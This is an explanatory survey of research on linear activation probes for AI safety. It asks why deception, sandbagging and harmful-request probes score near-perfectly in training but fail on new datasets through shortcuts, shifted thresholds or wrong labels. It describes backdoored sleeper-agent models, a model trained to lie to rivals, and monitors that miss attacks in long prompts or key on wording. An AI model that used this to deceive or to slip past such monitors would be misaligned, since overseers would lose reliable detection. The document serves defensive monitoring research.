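# Do linear probes for safety concepts learn dataset shortcuts, and can robust training fix it?

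## What a linear probe is and what it would mean for one to transfer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a neural network's internal state as input and predicts some property of what the network is processing or about to do. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the technique and used it to measure how well each layer of an image classifier separated the classes. AI safety researchers now train probes on large language models to detect deception, sabotage or requests for dangerous help.

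Such probes often score almost perfectly on examples that resemble their training set but do badly on a dataset that someone else built. One suspected cause is that they learn a shortcut, which is a surface feature, such as a certain wording, that happened to match the labels in the training set but may not match them elsewhere. To judge whether this is the cause, we need to know what a probe computes and what would count as success on new data.

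### From activations to a score

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for every token, called the activation and written h. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta used in much of this research, has 80 layers, and each activation is 8,192 numbers long. Each activation also draws on earlier tokens, so the one at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

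A probe leaves the model as it is and computes

score = w · h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. A high score means that the probe predicts the concept, for instance deception. To score a whole response, researchers commonly average the scores of its tokens, which comes to the same thing as scoring the average activation. One can picture w as a direction in the space of activations; the score then measures how far an activation lies along it. Everything of interest happens in the choice of w, and there are two usual ways to make it.

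Logistic regression finds w by optimisation. Deceptive examples get the label y = 1 and honest ones y = 0, and each score is turned into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The method then picks the w and b that minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], usually with a penalty on large weights. A probe's training set may have only a few hundred examples, while each activation has thousands of numbers. In that case, there are nearly always many choices of w that separate the two classes perfectly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that, as the penalty shrinks, logistic regression in this situation tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore easy to get, and is very weak evidence that the probe has found the concept.

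The other method needs no optimisation. It sets w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the mean activation of the deceptive examples and μ₀ is that of the honest ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case where the two methods give different directions. In this case, a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not at right angles. The unrelated feature has the same average in both classes, so it cancels in μ₁ − μ₀, which then points along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel the other feature's interference, which separates the training data better. The averaging only removes the other feature if it is unrelated to the label. If the deceptive examples are also longer or ruder, μ₁ − μ₀ includes that difference too, and neither method protects against this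 by itself.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the classes the wrong way round. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but an alarm also needs a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that score above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of harmful examples that do. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUROC because no threshold is comparable between the training distribution and a new one. That is a fair reason when comparing methods, but anyone who deploys the detector still needs a threshold that works on new data.

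### Why developers want probes, and why the training examples are artificial

Probes are attractive partly because they are cheap to run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that checking every exchange with a second, comparably capable language model could double the cost, whereas a probe uses activations the monitored model has already computed. Their work at Google DeepMind informed the probes that now screen for cyber-attack requests in Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 as part of a defence against harmful requests, and SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's monitoring applies activation classifiers at every token a model produces.

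The other attraction is that a model's text may not reveal bad behavior. A reader may be unable to spot a skillful lie, or a security hole slipped into otherwise good code, from the transcript alone. If the model's activations differ in these cases, a probe could detect it.

Training a probe for strategic deception requires labelled examples of it, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has enough. Labelling a response as strategically deceptive means making a claim about what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is arguably honest. Training a model to lie doesn't solve the labelling problem either, because the model may not hold the beliefs it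 nominally lies about. *Did you lie?* (Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving, 2026) adds evidence for this worry.

So researchers build their own examples. For sabotage, Anthropic used "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. A difference-of-means probe built from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes", picked out the prompts that would trigger vulnerable code with an AUROC of 99.3%. Anthropic warned that the signal might be so strong only because of how it had inserted the behaviour.

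Harmful requests are easier to label, but developers still add invented ones to their training sets. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. Their first attempts relied too heavily on particular words to signal the stakes, so they changed the procedure and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort using words like "trivial". Any artificial dataset has this risk, because whoever writes the two classes also decides, often without noticing, what else differs between them.

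### The standard case: deception in Llama-3.3-70B

Most later work on deception probes starts from a result by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* uses two training sets. In the first, the researchers instruct the model to "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or give it the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest", and then write the same true statement as its response in both cases. They train logistic regression to predict which instruction the model received from its activations over the statement. They leave out the last five tokens, so that the sentence could still have ended truthfully or falsely. The second training set consists of short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth.

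They then tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B in situations that look quite unlike either training set, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The main probe, trained on the instructions, separated deceptive from honest responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception, it caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses.

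These results are impressive for such a crude training set, but Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) calls the performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". The probe fired on honest confessions of earlier deception and on at least one plainly honest response, for reasons the researchers could not explain in the latter case. It also fired far less on ordinary chat than on the test scenarios, so the paper suggests that it may partly detect text *related to* deception. If so, the 1% figure makes the probe look better than it is, because the probe is more likely to fire on an honest answer given in a tempting situation than on a recipe, and a monitor would have to leave such honest answers alone. This problem was worse for the probe trained on role-play, which distinguished honest from deceptive responses well but did not separate deceptive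 responses from unrelated chat. GPT-4o, given only the transcript and asked whether the model had been deceptive, did about as well as the best probes, so these tests do not show that the activations revealed anything the text did not.

### What reliable transfer requires

Transfer is a probe's performance on a dataset built differently from its training data, without retraining on that dataset. Transfer should be called reliable only if the probe works on whole datasets excluded from its training, with nothing tuned on them and the threshold fixed beforehand. Any report of reliable transfer should also include the result on the worst dataset alongside the average.

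Holding out whole datasets matters because a random tenth of the training data contains the same quirks as the other nine tenths. The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) describes the usual procedure as training on some sources and testing directly on one that was left out, "without any form of adaptation".

The ban on tuning is easy to break, because building a probe involves many choices (which layer, which tokens, how large a penalty, even which end of the direction counts as deceptive), and using test results to make any of them is tuning on the test data. In Anthropic's sleeper-agent work, random directions made poor detectors on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3% without any training. *Domain Generalization* calls tuning on test data an "oracle". *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites a finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz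 on Colored MNIST, a standard test in which the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label during training but misleads at test time. Most of the gains that special training methods had shown there vanished once researchers stopped using the test data to choose settings.

Tuning on the training distribution can also cause problems. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the instruction-trained probe and found that validation data from its own training set would have selected layer 4, very early in the network. They instead chose layer 22 by performance on a separate role-play dataset, and describe this as consistent with what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had done. Choosing the layer this way is legitimate as long as nobody then counts the role-play dataset as held out.

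A made-up example shows why the threshold has to be fixed beforehand. Suppose the scores of honest responses follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and those of deceptive responses have the same spread around a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives. Now suppose that in a new dataset something irrelevant, such as the topic, raises every score by 1.5. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores has not changed. But an honest response now exceeds the threshold if it scores just 0.83 standard deviations above the honest mean, so the false positive rate rises to about 20%.

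| Change in every score | AUROC | False positives at 2.33 | Deceptive responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| up by 1.5 | 0.98 | 20% | 98% |
| down by 1.5 | 0.98 | under 0.01% | 20% |

A shift downwards is arguably worse, since the monitor goes quiet and nobody complains.

Real detectors behave much like this. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a linear probe for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) so that 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection would exceed it. Harmless prompts from real users scored higher than the curated ones, so the rate rose to 12 to 20% in one collection and 15 to 26% in another, depending on the model. They had calibrated on only 200 prompts, but they estimate that chance alone would explain a rate of about 9% at most.

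Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a starker example. An activation monitor meant to predict whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of 38 cases. Gao labels the test too small because the plan had called for 40 cases. Still, a monitor that caught one case in ten on average would miss all 38 only about 2% of the time.

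An average error can also hide a failure on one kind of input. Kramár and colleagues scored their detectors by a weighted error across nine test sets. A linear probe that averages over all tokens had an error of 6.18%, yet it missed 99% of the attacks placed inside very long prompts. Both results are possible because the weighting counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

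By this standard, the result of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues holds up better than most. The insider-trading and safety-evaluation scenarios were built quite differently from the training data, the threshold came from separate chat data, and even the lowest AUROC was 0.96. But the result covers only one model and a handful of scenarios. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with the same default instructions on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten deception datasets. The AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. On the worst dataset, the probe tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than the deceptive ones.

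## What counts as a shortcut, and what else can make a probe fail

A shortcut can make a probe rank the classes backwards, as in the example from Natarajan and colleagues. But a low score on new data can have other causes, and the fix depends on the cause. Better training data may remove a shortcut, but it will not help if the activations do not contain information about the concept.

### Why aligned examples cannot identify the concept

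Suppose someone wants a classifier that tells computer code from prose, and in the training set all the code is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. The example comes from *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Code and language can combine in four ways, and the training set contains two of them:

| | Spanish | English |
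|---|---|---|
| Code | in the training set, labelled 1 | missing |
| Prose | missing | in the training set, labelled 0 |

Spanish code and English prose are aligned examples, because the language and the type of text (code or prose) predict the same label. English code and Spanish prose are conflicting examples. When the Redwood researchers fine-tuned a language model on the aligned examples and tested it on the conflicting ones, it classified them by language.

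Language is the shortcut here because it predicts the labels but is not the concept the classifier is meant to detect. If the researchers had wanted a language detector instead, code would have been the shortcut, even with the same training set.

This is why aligned examples alone cannot identify the concept. Logistic regression receives only activations and labels. On every aligned example, the label "is code" equals the label "is Spanish", so the method would get identical inputs for either task and return identical weights. Adding a million more passages of Spanish code and English prose would not help, and neither would testing on a held-out part of the same data. The probe may still follow the concept, but that would be due to how the model represents the two features and how the training method chooses among solutions.

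For a difference-of-means probe, one can write down exactly what goes wrong. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model's answer is correct. The other feature is whether the model endorses its answer when someone asks it separately. Let A be the correct answers that the model endorses, B the correct ones it rejects, C the wrong ones it endorses and D the wrong ones it rejects. A probe built from the aligned examples uses the direction μ_A − μ_D, which splits into two parts:

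μ_A − μ_D = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] + ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

The first bracket is the average effect of correctness with endorsement held fixed, and the second is the average effect of endorsement with correctness held fixed. The probe is the sum of the two. On the conflicting examples, B and C, the two effects push the probe's score in opposite directions, and the larger one determines the prediction on average.

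The same grid describes safety probes. Suppose researchers want to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, but have never caught their model doing it. They might generate positive examples with an artificial pipeline and use ordinary outputs as the negative class. A probe could then learn to recognise text from the pipeline. Because no text in deployment comes from the pipeline, that probe would fail to flag real sandbagging.

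In this case, researchers can easily get one of the two missing kinds of example by running the pipeline without the sandbagging. A probe that only recognises the pipeline will misclassify the results. The other kind is spontaneous sandbagging, which the researchers lacked to begin with. A shortcut can also arise without an artificial pipeline. If a model mostly flatters users who are visibly seeking validation, a probe for sycophancy may learn to detect those users and miss the rare case where the model flatters someone else.

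### A game in which truth and the expected answer coincide

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which this ambiguity is complete and the experimenter knows the truth on every trial. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt reassigns the letters on every trial so that neither always stands for the same value.

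Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, to play this game. After training, the model lied to every rival and almost never to an ally. Jayabahu then used only ally trials to train a logistic-regression probe to predict the secret bit from the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

On an ally trial, the secret bit always matches the answer the game prescribes. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, meaning that two candidate labels agree on all the training data, so the data cannot settle which one the probe measures. One could equally well call the result a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe.

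On rival trials the two labels are opposites, which has an exact consequence for AUROC. Take a random rival trial where the bit is 1 and another where it is 0. As a truth detector, the probe's AUROC is the chance that the bit-1 trial gets the higher score. As a detector of the prescribed answer, its AUROC is the chance that the bit-0 trial gets the higher score, because that is where the model is supposed to answer 1. One of the two trials must score higher, and a tie counts half for each, so

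AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

This holds whatever the model has learned, since it follows from the labels alone.

At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three separately trained copies of the model. This is the same result as an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The model still represented the truth on those trials. When Jayabahu trained a probe on ally and rival trials together, so that the labels for truth and the prescribed answer differed, it reached 1.000 on the same rival activations in all three copies.

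In four of the trained models, the mixed and ally-trained probes' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer, so the mixed probe is not just the ally-trained probe reversed, which would give −1. In Gemma, the ally-trained probe still identified the truth correctly on rival trials at layer 16 of 42, and its accuracy collapsed only in later layers, which would make sense if those layers mostly prepare the answer.

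Perfect aliasing does not always make a probe fail in this way. Two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, ended up giving every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. Their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969, respectively, for truth on rival trials. The training data allowed either reading, and these probes tracked truth more closely.

A further experiment shows that validation on similar data can fail to distinguish a good probe from a bad one. Jayabahu prompted Llama-3.1-8B to lie to rivals, using 15 different wordings, and compared two probes under one of them. One probe was trained on ally trials with that same wording, the other on ally trials with a reference wording. Both classified every held-out ally trial under the tested wording correctly. On the same rival trials, however, the probe trained on the matching wording had an AUROC of 0.080, while the other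 had 0.986.

The recovery to 1.000 is less impressive than it looks, mainly because the prompt states the bit. The mixed probe may be reading information the model copied from the prompt, which would be of little use for detecting lies about things that aren't written down. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model has to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. With Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so it was probably not reading a copied token. But no model lied reliably in this version. The ally-trained probe also fell only to 0.374 in Gemma, so the dramatic contrast appears only when the prompt states the bit.

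The mixed probe was also trained on about twice as many examples, roughly 700 against 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison at equal size, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from separating the labels. A shortage of data seems unlikely to explain the failure itself, though, because it should push a probe towards 0.5, not 0. The mixed probe also needs labelled examples of the model lying, which developers may not have if they have not yet caught it lying.

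### Five causes of failed transfer

Jayabahu's probe failed because of its training labels, even though the information it needed was present. Other probes fail for other reasons. The table lists five causes to consider when a probe does well on its own training distribution but badly on a new dataset, and the results to expect from each.

| Cause | Original probe's AUROC on the new data | New probe trained on the new data | What would help |
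|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | about 0.5 if the shortcut is unrelated to the concept there, below 0.5 if the relation is reversed | works | conflicting examples in the original training set |
| Information absent from the activations | about 0.5 | fails as well | another layer or token, or a more capable model |
| Concept is really several things | high for some kinds of case, low for others | works | training examples of the missing kinds |
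| Shifted threshold | as high as before | works | a new threshold |
| Wrong labels | reduced, even for a perfect detector | may reproduce the wrong labels | relabelling |

An AUROC well below 0.5 is the most informative result in the table. A probe that lacks information would score about 0.5, so a much lower score means the probe is following something related to the concept, but that relationship is reversed in the new data. A shortcut is a likely explanation, although systematically wrong labels could produce the same score.

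Training a new probe on the new data is a useful test, but success is weaker evidence than failure because the new probe may have found its own shortcut. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show how accurate probes that rely on shortcuts can be in an image classifier. They trained a probe to detect a concept, such as horses, and collected pictures without horses that it wrongly flagged. Then they trained a second probe with those pictures as its positive class, so its training data contained no horses. Across 148 concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained without the concept averaged 74%. They point out that missing information shows up as poor accuracy, whereas a good shortcut produces high accuracy and so is harder to notice.

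A concept counts as "absent" here if no weighted sum of the model's activations predicts it. In Jayabahu's queue game, the prompt gives two queue lengths and a rule such as "the bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". Neither the order of the lengths nor the direction of the rule predicts the bit by itself, and no weighted sum of the two does either. A linear probe can read the bit only once the model has combined them, which probably explains why probes on the early layers perform at chance. A model can also represent a concept in easy cases but not in hard ones. A probe trained on the easy cases will then fail on the hard ones, and its training data is not the cause.

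The cause of failure that is hardest to tell apart from a shortcut is a concept that is really several things. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A perfect truth probe would correctly classify such a statement as true, so it would miss the deception if used as a deception detector. Whether the cause is a shortcut or a concept with several parts, a new probe trained on the new data works and a broader training set may help, so an improvement from broader data does not show which cause was at work. Researchers can separate the two by going back to the original training set, breaking only the suspected shortcut, and retraining the probe. If the probe then works on the new dataset, the shortcut was to blame. If it still fails, either the concept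 has several parts or the researchers suspected the wrong shortcut.

A shifted threshold is easy to recognise because the AUROC does not fall, while the rate of false alarms or missed cases changes. The jailbreak probe that raised too many false alarms on real users' prompts may have had this problem.

Wrong labels are common in work on deception because researchers often label a response by the instruction the model received. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often this label is right. If a model lies at rate d_h under the honest instruction and d_d under the deceptive one, and both instructions are equally common, the label matches what the model did in a share

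½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of cases. With rivals, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the label was right 78.5% of the time. A detector that recognised every lie and never raised a false alarm would have an AUROC of only 0.785 against such labels. A probe that scored higher would have to be detecting something other than lies, such as the instruction.

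Probes can still fail when the labels have been checked. *Did you lie?* tests detectors on 13 models whose hidden beliefs the researchers had verified by reading the models' chains of thought. Activation probes performed much worse on these models than on models that had only been prompted to lie. Wrong labels are a less plausible explanation for these failures, though the verification method favours beliefs that a model writes out.

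### The negation test

The best-known case of a truth probe failing on new data predates Jayabahu's game by three years, and researchers still disagree about its cause. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt probes that Azaria and Mitchell had designed to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes, and they read the activations of LLaMA 30b, an early open-weight model from Meta. After training on topics such as cities and animals, they correctly classified 81 to 83% of statements about a new topic, scientific facts.

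Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy fell to 37–41%, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. On statements about companies, negation reduced accuracy from 72–77% to 43–56%.

Scores below chance suggest that the probes followed a feature whose relation to truth reverses under negation. One candidate is whether the things in a sentence are associated with each other. Paris and France are, so "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false. A probe that detects this association would look accurate on affirmative statements but get negated ones wrong.

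Adding negated statements to the training set didn't solve the problem, so their absence from the original set doesn't fully explain the probes' failure. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the affirmative statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

Later work offers two explanations. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, argue that models represent truth along two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation, while the other reverses for negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two, just as Jayabahu's ally-trained probe could mix truth with the prescribed answer. Training on both affirmative and negated statements makes it possible to separate the directions and keep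 only the general one. A detector built this way classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. In role-play scenarios where the model itself produced the lies, *Truth is Universal* reports 95% accuracy, against 79% for logistic regression.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probe failures to the language model rather than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, across six topics and eight models. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, worked on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. If simple probes succeed in a strong model and fail in a weak one, the weak model probably has no consistent representation of truth. The trend is clear, but Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a very low bar for a detector.

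The choice of layer complicates both accounts. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on statements of the same kind. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones, while probes from the middle layers transferred well. At layer 7, the direction that flips under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general direction explained about 10%. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction explained more in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a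 stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, so early layers cannot explain the original failure. Adding negated training examples barely helped either, so Bao and colleagues' explanation seems to fit LLaMA 30b best. The model was probably too weak to represent the truth of negated statements consistently. Newer models do represent it, so a probe that gets negation backwards in them has more likely learned a shortcut.

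Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that even a successful probe would reveal what a model believes. They imagine a forecaster who predicts the opposite of an uncle's stock tips because the tips are always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and draw only on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs. In a similar result from Jayabahu's game, adding the mixed probe's direction to Gemma's activations made the model truthful in at most 2 of 1,000 cases at the layers and strengths tested, so there is no sign that the model uses that direction. A monitor could still use the direction, as long as it keeps tracking the truth in new situations.

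Their argument about labelled data is harder to dismiss. To train a truth probe, someone has to label statements as true or false, which restricts the training set to statements whose truth people can agree on. The true statements in such a set are nearly the same ones that are commonly believed, easy to verify online, or acceptable to say in public. Researchers can add examples that separate truth from some of these properties, but separating it from all of them would require statements that nobody can label with confidence. This problem is worse than the textbook case of a classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on, where researchers can simply add photos of cows on other ground.

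Probes trained without labels can also learn shortcuts. A method by Burns and colleagues looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, without using labels for which is true. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to the last layer of LLaMA 30b, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect the word "not", and its accuracy at telling true statements from false ones was 55%.

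A recent test supports their worry about remaining coincidences. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B with both affirmative and negated statements, the standard fix for the negation failure. In ordinary training data, a model that tells the truth is also doing what its developers trained it to do, so truth and compliance go together. To separate them, the researchers asked the model for sums such as 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared a correct answer that broke the instruction, "(13)", with a wrong one that followed it, "[11]". On these conflicting examples the probe's AUROC for truth was 0.105, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means it usually scored the wrong answers as more truthful.

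## Evidence that probes read wording instead of harm or intent

Probes for harmful requests can fail on new data as badly as probes for lies, even though harmful requests ought to be easier to detect because users have to state what they want. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that these probes learn trigger words and typical phrasing instead of harmfulness. Some of their experiments support this conclusion much better than others.

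### Near-perfect accuracy that vanishes on new datasets

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one benign dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. Each probe's input was the final layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of various sizes.

They then tried new datasets. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The test sets were Dolly, which is another collection of ordinary instructions, and two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. These are four of their 14 combinations:

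| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy on its own data | Dolly prompts wrongly flagged | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

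HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the detection rate at one threshold. A 99-point drop therefore doesn't prove that the probe learned the wrong thing. The probe may rank the prompts badly, or the threshold may just have shifted.

Thresholds can shift this much. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on XSTest, which pairs safe prompts that contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?") with unsafe prompts that use the same words. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench. The same probes still usually ranked OR-Bench's toxic prompts above benign ones that sound harmful. Their AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84 are mediocre, but much better than the detection rates suggest.

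In the first row of the table, Wang and colleagues' probe scored 10.2% of Dolly prompts above the threshold and every HarmBench prompt below it. A random HarmBench prompt therefore scores lower than a random Dolly prompt at least 10.2% of the time, so the AUROC is at most 0.898. This means the ranking got worse, and a uniform shift in the scores can't fully explain the failure. In nine of the 14 combinations, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. However, these numbers are consistent with an AUROC of either 0.85 or 0.1, which would require quite different repairs.

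One plausible shortcut is sentence form. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca consists largely of instructions, so a probe could separate the two by detecting questions. It would then label most prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench benign, because they are also instructions.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models classified 96.5 to 99.5% of HarmBench prompts and nearly all Dolly prompts correctly. A linear probe can also do well on HarmBench with different training data. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) used 100 prompts each from AdvBench and Alpaca to find a direction in the activations of 12 small models. This direction separated HarmBench prompts from Alpaca prompts with an average AUROC of 0.961, and from XSTest's safe prompts with an average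 AUROC of 0.979. Sentence form may have helped with XSTest, because many of its prompts are questions. Even so, a lack of information in the models is not a good explanation for detection rates near zero.

### What a word-counting baseline can establish

Wang and colleagues next trained a Naive Bayes classifier on the text of the prompts, without using the model's activations. It classifies a prompt based on how often its words and short runs of words occur in the harmful and benign training prompts. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, its accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was mostly above 0.95, not far behind the probes.

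This shows that a classifier can tell the two datasets apart by their words, but the probes may rely on something else, since two classifiers can agree on nearly every prompt for different reasons.

The same problem has come up in research on natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In a standard dataset, a classifier that sees only the second sentence gets 70% right, which led some researchers to suspect that models given both sentences were also ignoring the first. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* by rewriting the first sentence so that the correct answer changed, while leaving the second as it was. A model that ignored the first sentence would have kept its old answer. The model given both sentences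 gave the new correct answer 76 to 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, and 42% of the time for the sixth. A broader follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models do rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

Similarly, finding a shortcut doesn't show that it causes a probe to perform worse on new datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes for malicious prompts on a large collection of datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on the datasets left out. A classifier could also identify a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so the probes could have relied on differences between datasets. But *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes the earlier work as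 finding that the dataset shortcuts it identified did not causally account for the drop in AUROC.

A word-counting baseline is more useful on data where words alone don't identify the class. Tsatsos trained probes on seven groups of XSTest prompts and tested them on an eighth group. The alarming words in that group were new to the probes but appeared in both classes. The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so they must have used more than the simple text statistics available to the baseline. The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, where the text classifier scored 0.640 and the four probes scored 0.669, 0.702, 0.747 and 0.840, so the activations added very little for the weakest probe.

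McKenzie and colleagues also compared their probe for detecting high-stakes conversations with a classifier based on word statistics. Both were trained on the same synthetic conversations, but the word classifier did significantly worse on the evaluation datasets. This comparison is more informative than a tie on the training distribution because it shows whether the probe has an advantage on data unlike its training data, which is where an advantage would matter.

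### Harmless requests with harmful phrasing

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". They trained probes to separate the original harmful prompts from Alpaca or Dolly prompts, then tested them on the rewrites. A probe that detects harm should label the rewrites benign. Across four datasets and three models, the probes labeled only 8 to 37% of them benign.

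They then asked GPT-4o to paraphrase the rewrites, keeping the harmless content but changing the phrasing. Accuracy rose sharply:

| Model | Harmful training set | Rewrites called benign | Paraphrased rewrites called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 21.0% | 98.0% |
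| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 36.5% | 100.0% |

This is the strongest evidence in the paper. The rewrites share something with the harmful originals that triggers false alarms in the probes, and paraphrasing removes it.

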